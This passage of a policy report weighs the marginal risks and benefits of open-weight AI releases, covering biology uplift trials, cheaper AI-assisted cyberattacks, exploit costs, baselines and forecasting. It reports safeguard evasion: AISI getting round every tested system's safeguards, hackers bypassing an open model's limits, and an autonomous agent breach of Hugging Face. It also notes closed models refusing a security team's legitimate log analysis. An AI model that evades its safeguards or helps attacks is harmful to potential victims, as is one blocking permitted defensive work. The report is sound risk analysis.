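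Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, instead asked 527 non-experts to write complete attack plans. They gave each participant a fictional attacker's biography and budget, and compared plans written with the internet alone to plans written with an unreleased model. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

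The model produced material uplift in the radiological plans but not in biology. Amazon therefore added training data and updated its content filter, after which the model stayed below the threshold. Neither fix would last on open weights. The threshold was also high enough that it could miss a smaller uplift in biology. The experts' estimates were guesses, because nobody carried out any of the plans. Their lowest average estimates for an AI-assisted biological plan were a 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties.

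The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site and described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped lab for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

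The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

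Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to yield significant results.

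| Trial | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, with models from 2023 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference |
| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Write a protocol for recovering a virus | Odds × 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | Odds × 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 non-experts in biology, 527 in all | Plan an attack | No material uplift in biology |
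| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Complete three laboratory tasks | Success rate × 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

NTIA's statement is therefore out of date for written work. It might still have been true of novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025, although a moderate uplift fits the data at least as well.

### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

Part of the explanation is that laboratory work takes physical skill. A novice has to keep cells free of contamination and recognise healthy ones by eye, and watching someone do the work may teach these skills better than reading about them. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

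People are also bad at getting the best out of a model. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest model working alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to several models scored 25. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never showed it a photograph. Heavier use didn't obviously help, though. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. AISI reports the opposite from its own laboratory studies, where novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. (Persistent people may simply do more of both.)

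The models also made mistakes. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In one of their examples, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

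The reason novices failed in the 2025 trial matters a lot for forecasting. Better models would help only a little if the problem was poor manual skill. But if bad advice was part of the problem, newer models have already removed some of it, and the trial understates what a novice could do with a 2026 model. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial that would show by how much.

The result also depends on what information the comparison group has. In one test that Zhang and colleagues used, every participant received the scientific paper describing the method, and the advantage of AI disappeared (53 per cent with it, 58 without). A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret, but it makes sense that a model adds less for people who already have the key document.

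Progress can also be hard to see when a procedure is long. Participants with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But if most people in both groups fail at a late step, a lead at the earlier steps hardly changes the number who finish.

Such a trial could overstate or understate the danger. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But its participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, could not ask anybody for help, and were not committed to a cause. Trained biologists may be able to do the most with a capable model, but none of the trials in the table put them in a laboratory.

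Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Automation could weaken that safeguard further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments. He notes that people still built and stocked the laboratory and stepped in when equipment failed, and that its developers did not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

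A large uplift in the laboratory does not necessarily raise risk by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future trial that found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently expected the other factors that determine risk to limit much of the increase.

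Trials like Active Site's are slow. According to METR (2026), that trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a good guide. But it limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight releases.

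### Cheaper and faster cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs fewer of these steps, because software can do much of the work that people do by hand in biology. Researchers have therefore mostly tested the models alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which followed novices through hacking exercises, notes that less is known about how AI affects the people who use it. As a result, cybersecurity research has no equivalent of Active Site's trial, but it has much better evidence about cost and real attacks.

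AISI compared the cost of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time, using the developers' advertised prices:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than the closed model it was compared with, in a comparison limited to tasks that both models had mastered. On AISI's simulated corporate network, a full-length run cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with either version of Opus, but V4-Pro got less far, and a lower price per run saves nothing on a task the model always fails.

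Price matters because criminals can attack many targets. An attempt is worth making when its chance of success, multiplied by the likely takings, exceeds its cost. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and brings in $2,000. The average attempt then earns $2, which would cover V4-Pro's 28 cents but not Opus 4.5's $12.50. Attackers have other costs, such as servers and laundering the money, so the real difference is smaller. But a fall in price can expose people who weren't previously worth attacking, even if the model can't do anything new.

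Speed matters because, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out, most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet. When a developer publishes a fix, a skilled reader can tell from the changed code where the flaw was. Working out how to exploit it used to require scarce expertise. In Epoch AI's October test, GLM-5.3 did this work for Firefox at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Since one exploit works against everybody who hasn't updated, an attacker who used it on 10,000 victims would spend about ten cents on each.

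Closed models can also turn patches into working exploits. Claude Mythos Preview built them from eight of the 18 recent Firefox patches Anthropic gave it. It also produced eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Axios reports that the slowest of these took under six hours. Anthropic's public models also built some exploits after the company switched off their safeguards.

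These are still laboratory results, but evidence from real attacks began to accumulate in the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

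Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number exploited has grown roughly in line with the total.

However, if attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws while the total doubles, the number they exploit also doubles. At 1.4 per cent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. The share also doesn't measure damage, because a single flaw can affect one company or a million. A constant share could even hide a worsening problem, because the share should fall if defenders use AI to find thousands of obscure flaws that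 no criminal would bother with. The fact that it hasn't fallen suggests that attackers are keeping up.

The NCSC's finding is also limited because the agency gave no count and could describe only attacks that somebody had noticed. Skilled attackers with new methods are the hardest to notice, so detected attacks will tend to look unoriginal.

The evidence suggests that the rate at which cyber capability is converted into harm is well above zero, and that for now AI adds to harm mainly by making attacks more numerous and faster. This makes it hard to forecast harm from exploit benchmarks, because the attacks the NCSC described hardly needed the skills those benchmarks measure. The price of a competent agent may have predicted the autumn's attacks better than the best agent's benchmark score.

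Adoption also seems to have changed quickly. In June, a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its limits. But Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, said much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI "has not caught up with the desire to do so". The marked rise that the NCSC reported began less than three months later.

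### Which model did it?

To connect an attack to a model's release, an investigator needs to know which model the attacker used and whether another would have worked just as well. Incident reports rarely include either piece of information.

A victim's records contain the commands that reached its machines, but usually no information about the software that wrote them. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is a model plus the software that runs it, and open-source agent software can just as easily run a closed model. NTIA's 2024 chapter was similarly vague, saying that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details.

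Developers of closed models sometimes ban customers who use the models in attacks and publish the case, but nobody can do this when an attacker runs an open model on their own computer. Public lists of incidents therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that use closed models, and a lack of confirmed cases involving an open model is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

Knowing which model attackers used would not show whether they could have attacked without it. Criminals already buy stolen access keys and ways around closed models' safeguards, and the NCSC mentioned resold access alongside open models. Suppose 100 attackers used an open model, and 60 of them would otherwise have bought illicit access to a closed one. Without the open model, there would have been at most 40 fewer attackers, even though accurate incident reports would list it for all 100.

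How many would switch to closed models depends on those models' safeguards, which vary by subject and have improved in places. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the novices with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards of mid-2025, so a closed model would have been adequate for them. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the time needed varies. For biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours with another, the two having been released six months apart. AISI found weaker safeguards in most other subjects. If this holds for cyber, hackers can replace an open model with a closed one more easily than would-be bioterrorists can.

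The timing of a rise in attacks is weak evidence of its cause. The NCSC's rise began in September, just after Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. But some attackers may have spent the summer building tools around GLM-5.2, and companies release new models so often that almost any change in crime will closely follow a release. Comparing different kinds of attack would be a better test. If open weights are driving the rise, attacks that rely on capabilities new to the latest open model should increase soon after its release, and other attacks should not. This test would require agencies to publish monthly counts by method, and to record which model an attacker used whenever police seize the attacker's computer.

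### Attackers first, defenders later?

Many people who worry about open models expect attackers to benefit before defenders do. An attacker can use a new model the day it appears and needs only one way in. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. Security teams often test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many fixes require taking a system offline.

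The time for which a company is exposed to a published flaw is roughly

exposed time = time to install the fix − time to build an exploit

and zero if the company is quicker. Suppose that attackers used to need 21 days to turn a fix into an exploit. A company that installed fixes within 15 days was safe, and one that took 30 days was exposed for nine. If attackers need only six hours, the careful company is exposed for nearly 15 days and the slow one for nearly 30. This has started to happen. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten.

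By the same formula, once an exploit takes six hours, even an infinitely fast attacker can add only six hours to the exposure. Any further change has to come from the defenders, who could cut the exposure by weeks.

Those who expect defenders to gain more over time add that a developer can fix a flaw once for everyone. Firefox is their best example. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla, which develops the browser, as saying that it fixed 22 security flaws in one version with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in another with help from an early version of Mythos Preview. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and its developers can search it with a better model before attackers can, they may eventually remove most of those that anyone could find. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*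 (2025) describes a possible later stage in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor.

Whether defenders keep up depends on maintainers having the time and money to act. Mozilla had a team working around the clock. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes its results to better models and to better methods for steering them and filtering their output. An abandoned program or an old router has nobody to fix it, so its flaws stay open while attackers' tools improve. Defenders could well come out ahead in browsers and fall behind in neglected equipment, in which case a single forecast for cybersecurity would be misleading. In biology, where defences can take years, it is harder to see how defenders would catch up at all.

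At present the two sides predict much the same thing, since both expect a bad period at the start. The following measurements would begin to separate them:

| Measurement | If attackers keep their lead | If defenders overtake them |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a published fix to its installation | Stays at weeks | Falls to days or hours |
| Serious flaws that each stronger model finds in the same well-maintained program | Stays high | Falls as the old flaws run out |
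| Share of the flaws used in attacks that defenders had already found | Stays low | Rises |
| Losses at organisations that install fixes promptly | Rise as models improve | Level off or fall |

We can't use VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent for this, because the share would stay constant if attackers and defenders were speeding up at the same rate. The test on a well-maintained program is probably the quickest to run, and we already have the first two data points from Firefox. The jump from 22 flaws to 271 shows that the browser still had many left when Opus 4.6 had finished. If a much stronger model now searches the repaired code and finds only a few dozen, the defenders' case will look much better.

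## What one release adds: benefits, risks and the choice of baseline

Some of the harm that people do with a newly released model would have happened without it, and so would some of the good. A criminal who downloads the model might otherwise have used an older one, and a hospital might have paid for a closed one. What the release adds is the difference between two outcomes:

marginal effect = outcome if the developer publishes the weights − outcome if it does not

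The marginal effect of a release is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes, so they have to choose a baseline to estimate the other. Their choice can change the size of the estimated effect, or even turn it from a net benefit into a net harm.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much open models add to a given kind of misuse. One of their examples was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

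1. Describe the threat. Lone hackers, small groups and governments could all use a model to look for flaws to exploit.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and add layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
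4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model for this purpose. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably catch misuse, because attackers and defenders make similar requests.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. Defenders could use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
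6. State the assumptions. Here, defenders had to keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence had to stay roughly stable as models improved.

They judged this marginal risk to be low, but reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of people without their consent. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, anyone can then use the fine-tuned model without special skill, and many of these models run on a phone. There were already documented victims. A single judgment about the risk of open models would therefore have been wrong in one of these two cases.

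Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found all but one incomplete. Four, including those on cybersecurity and biosecurity, offered no evidence at the fourth step. The biosecurity study had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but people could already find such information online. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were mistaken.

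Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on vulnerability detection needs another look. Attackers now use cheap open models, so a fresh analysis might well reach a different answer at the fourth step. It should check the assumption of a stable balance, which Kapoor and colleagues, to their credit, stated explicitly.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and can't account for harms nobody has thought of.

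### Savings, and what counts as adoption

Benefits need the same test, because not everything people do with an open model is a benefit of publishing it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) applied the test in monetary terms by studying OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, or 87 per cent less. Open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on a graduate-level science benchmark. Yet they handled only 21 per cent of the tokens and earned 4 per cent of the revenue.

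Nagle and Yue estimated two kinds of saving from open models and scaled both up to the whole 2025 market, which they put at $35.1 billion. Customers would have saved $24.8 billion if they had switched whenever an open model was both better and cheaper than their closed one. If open models had not existed, their users would have paid an extra $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good.

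Only the smaller figure measures what open models were adding. The $24.8 billion is what customers could have gained by switching to open models that were already available. Another release would add some of that gain only if it led more of them to switch, and they may have had good reasons not to. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in a brand and aversion to foreign models. The open models may also have been worse than they appeared, because Nagle and Yue compared models on public benchmarks, where open models tend to look better than they do on private ones.

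The smaller figure is probably too low, because it assumes that closed models would have cost the same without open competitors. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to an open model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. On Nagle and Yue's figures, customers spent roughly $34 billion on closed models in 2025. If closed models would have cost 4 per cent more without open ones, that saving alone is over $1.3 billion, more than the top of their range.

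They also left out models that people run on their own machines, the value of fine-tuning, and the value of ideas that spread between developers. OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of the market or less, so scaling up its figures requires the strong assumption that its customers are typical.

Adoption figures vary just as much with what people count. PyTorch reports that about 63 per cent of companies actively use open models, citing research that Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation. A company with one small internal tool counts as much in that figure as one that has built its whole business on open weights. Open models' share was 21 per cent when measured in tokens and 4 per cent when measured in dollars. Downloads are even harder to interpret, because they don't show how much people used a model or what they would have used instead.

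### Research, privacy and competition

Other benefits are harder to put in dollars. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a stake in how such benefits are judged.

Some research is impossible without weights. Researchers who study how a network works internally need to see and alter its internal values, which an ordinary programming interface doesn't allow. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas closed developers regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights alone are not enough for some questions. To find out how a model acquired a bias, for example, researchers need its training data.

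The next open-weight release may add little to some research. Researchers can probably use last year's model to study how networks store facts, but they need a newer one to study an ability that only the newest models have. Similarly, a hospital that uses an open model privately to summarise patient records gets most of the benefit from the first one that does it well enough. A better model helps mainly with the records that the first got wrong.

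Openness should help competition, because companies can build on a model without paying to train it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. However, open weights do little to reduce concentration in the chip market. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the overall effect on competition a key evidence gap. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found so few studies of open weights' economic impact that it drew on research into open-source software and open science instead. Those are imperfect guides, since a large model costs much more to run than ordinary software, which costs almost nothing.

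Researchers also disagree about whether open models make society more robust. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to produce more varied systems, which are less likely to fail in the same way. Tse and colleagues warn that many products may rest on a few open models and share their flaws, with nobody able to push a fix to all of them. Both could happen, and which effect is larger depends on how many base models people build on and how much they change them.

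The spread of power is perhaps the hardest benefit to measure. The developer of a closed model decides what it may be used for and what it should refuse, while users of open weights can decide for themselves. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people in poorer countries study and adapt advanced models. A dollar estimate leaves out this spread of power, and there is no obvious other unit to use.

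### The Hugging Face breach

Supporters of openness also argue that defenders need open models, and a breach in July 2026 gave them a good example. An autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts most open weights. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Axios reported the following month that the breach involved OpenAI's models.

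Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. Kapoor and colleagues had pointed out this difficulty in 2024. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

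Hugging Face attributes the detection of the attack to its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, and names GLM-5.2 only for the analysis. However, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both credit GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but his company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

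The benefit of publishing GLM-5.2 depends on the alternative. It saved the team days over analysing the log by hand, and it also made a large difference compared with closed models, because those the team tried wouldn't do the work. Closed developers could reduce that advantage by giving security teams vetted access in advance. Other open models were also available, including Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had published in April. If Kimi K2.6 could have done the same analysis, GLM-5.2 added only what it did better. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't compare the two models.

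The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible dangerous uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's argument for defence overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face also had engineers who could set up a large model during an attack. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's site, urges other security teams to set one up beforehand. An organisation that doesn't will benefit much less from the same weights.

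An open model can have some defensive successes that don't depend on publishing its weights. Axios reports that Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Z.ai could do both without releasing the weights. The release adds only the flaws that other people find, including those in code they aren't willing to send to Z.ai.

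### Why benefits are as hard to extrapolate as harms

To predict the Hugging Face case, a forecaster in 2024 would have had to foresee an intrusion by AI agents, closed models that refused to help the victim, and an open model good enough to analyse the log. Each was plausible, but few people would have included the combination in an estimate of benefits. Forecasters who extend a current trend count the uses that already exist, which may not include a general-purpose model's most valuable uses or its most harmful misuses. Omitting a benefit or a harm makes the forecast wrong, and there is no reason to expect the omissions to cancel out.

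Savings are also hard to forecast because they depend on the gap between the prices of open and closed models, and both prices change. The 87 per cent that Nagle and Yue found was an average for one summer. In AISI's comparison on hacking tasks a year later, the gap was about 60 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 98 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The saving from using an open model can shrink even if the percentage gap in price stays the same. If open and closed prices both fell to a fifth of their 2025 level, the gap would still be 87 per cent, but the saving on a million tokens would drop from $1.63 to 33 cents. Customers would have to use five times as many tokens to save the same amount. A closed developer might also cut its prices in response to an open release. Its customers would then benefit from the open weights without using them, and the release would look like a failure in the usage figures.

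### Four baselines

An invented example illustrates how much depends on the comparison. Suppose that we could measure all harm and benefit in the same units:

| Available technology | Harm per year | Benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 100 | 0 |
| Closed models only | 120 | 200 |
| Closed models and existing open ones | 140 | 250 |
| All of these and the new open model | 160 | 265 |

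Compared with a world without AI, the last row has 60 more units of harm and 265 more of benefit, a net gain of 205. Compared with closed models only, the net gain is 25. But compared with the open models that already exist, the new one adds 20 units of harm and 15 of benefit, a net loss of 5. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, the release only brings that loss forward. Releasing a month before the rival would mean a net loss of about 0.4 units.

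These numbers serve different purposes. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what the release would change, so its baseline should include existing models and any that are about to be released. A comparison with no AI attributes all of AI's effects so far, good and bad, to the new model, but it is still useful to a government that wants to know whether total harm has become intolerable.

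People assessing a release should measure its benefits and risks against the same baseline, whichever one they choose. If similar weights are already available, a new release probably adds little risk and little benefit. Measuring the harms against existing open models and the benefits against no AI can make almost any release look good, while swapping those baselines can make almost any release look terrible.

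Closed models are an awkward baseline because of their safeguards. A closed model should count only to the extent that attackers can actually use it. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 in biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse harmful requests, to represent what attackers might get by evading o3's safeguards. OpenAI had recently begun treating a stronger closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as a High risk in biology. If the researchers had used that product as the baseline and ignored its safeguards, an open model that could help novices create biological threats might have seemed to add nothing.

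*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies do not consistently specify whether developers compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account in some way. Some of their policies allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

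### Small additions and large totals

There are good reasons to judge a release by what it adds. A developer controls only its own model. If people can already download an equally dangerous one, withholding another deprives would-be users of its benefits and barely hinders a determined attacker. Without a baseline, critics can blame a model for providing information that anyone could find on Wikipedia. Williams and colleagues add that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, but researchers can often compare two models.

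The argument that an equivalent model is already available, though, holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths. The argument is also weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice, which increase with the number of users even if the models are identical.

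A developer also has to establish that the other model is equivalent. Public benchmarks can overstate an open model's practical ability, so a developer that relies on them may wrongly conclude that a dangerous skill is already freely available, and then release the first open model that has it.

The most serious objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose that ten releases in a row each add 5 per cent to the risk that existed just before them. The total increase is

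1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent, although every developer can truthfully say that its model added only 5. The risk doubles by the fifteenth release. A limit of 10 per cent per release, with the baseline updated each time, would never stop any of them. The same limit measured from the original level of risk would stop the second, because 1.05² is slightly more than 1.10.

People on different sides of the argument accept that small marginal risks can add up. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk before anyone assesses marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, but warned that a series of open releases could raise risk to dangerous levels even if no single release added much. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

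However, the total risk won't grow if better defences reduce it by just under 5 per cent between releases, which is enough to cancel each increase. Developers and governments would have to measure the defences as well as the models to know whether this was happening.

Developers can also reply that their own restraint would achieve little. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, people would soon have had similar weights. Özcan and colleagues also point out that without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

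How much one company can reduce the risk by withholding its model depends on how the risk accumulates. If each of the ten releases separately raises the risk by 5 per cent and one developer withholds its model, the total rises by 55 per cent instead of 63. If the risk depends only on the best open model published, and the other developers would reach the same level regardless, the risk still rises by 63 per cent. The actual effect is probably between these two, since attackers don't all use the best model and some would combine several.

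The objection and the reply are compatible, because a single developer may be unable to prevent the increase even though all ten together could. Two developers with equivalent models can each argue that the other is about to publish, so their own release adds nothing. Both then publish, and the weights become available even though neither considers itself responsible. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* objects that this reasoning is a version of "everyone else is doing it" and makes cooperation harder. Whether cooperation is possible is a factual question about companies and governments. A developer acting alone should assess the effect of its own release, but a government that could bind all ten developers should assess the combined effect of the whole series.

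### Frequent gains and rare disasters

After people have chosen a baseline, they still have to subtract harms from benefits. Many of the benefits are modest and frequent, such as a cheaper chatbot or a faster translation. Researchers can detect these within months from sales records or surveys, but the worst harms may happen once or never.

Nagle and Yue's figures illustrate how hard it is to subtract the risks of open models from their benefits. They estimate that open models saved users between $0.35 billion and $1.23 billion in 2025. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, raising its yearly chance by between one in 2,900 and one in 800 would cancel those savings. If customers had also saved the $24.8 billion that Nagle and Yue thought they were missing, even an increase of one in 40 would not have cancelled the gain.

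We can't learn from experience which side of such a threshold we are on. Ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly probability as high as 26 per cent, which is about 200 times the higher of the two thresholds based on actual savings. Two people could therefore agree about every recorded attack and every dollar saved and still disagree about whether open models do more good than harm, because one thinks the added chance of catastrophe is one in 500 and the other one in 50,000.

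Some benefits may also be rare and enormous. An open model might help a hospital network stop a deadly attack, or help a small laboratory find a treatment that nobody else was looking for. A comparison that includes speculative harms but only routine benefits is biased against release, and the reverse is biased in favour of it.

Totals also do not show who gains and who loses. A company's savings on software do not compensate the victim of a faked sexual image. But harms of this kind are frequent enough to count, so researchers could estimate them from reports by victims and platforms, without guessing the probability of an event that has never happened.

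## Expert forecasts and their record

When there have been too few catastrophes to estimate probabilities from, researchers can ask well-informed people for their estimates and judge them by how accurate their earlier ones were. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve. But before Active Site's laboratory trial, they greatly overestimated how much models would help novices.

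### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if the forecasters know beforehand what would make it true. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

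Forecasts about open-weight models need to define "catching up", which can mean several things. For example, FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, asks whether an open-weight model will lead a major benchmark ranking on at least a quarter of the days in 2027.

Once the answers are in, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some questions are much easier than others, so people can improve their raw scores by choosing easy ones. The forecasting site GJ Open therefore ranks its users mainly by how they did compared with the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

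Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* supplies a small example. It analyses a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of a danger from its models during 2025:

| Danger | Median forecast | Did OpenAI raise it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
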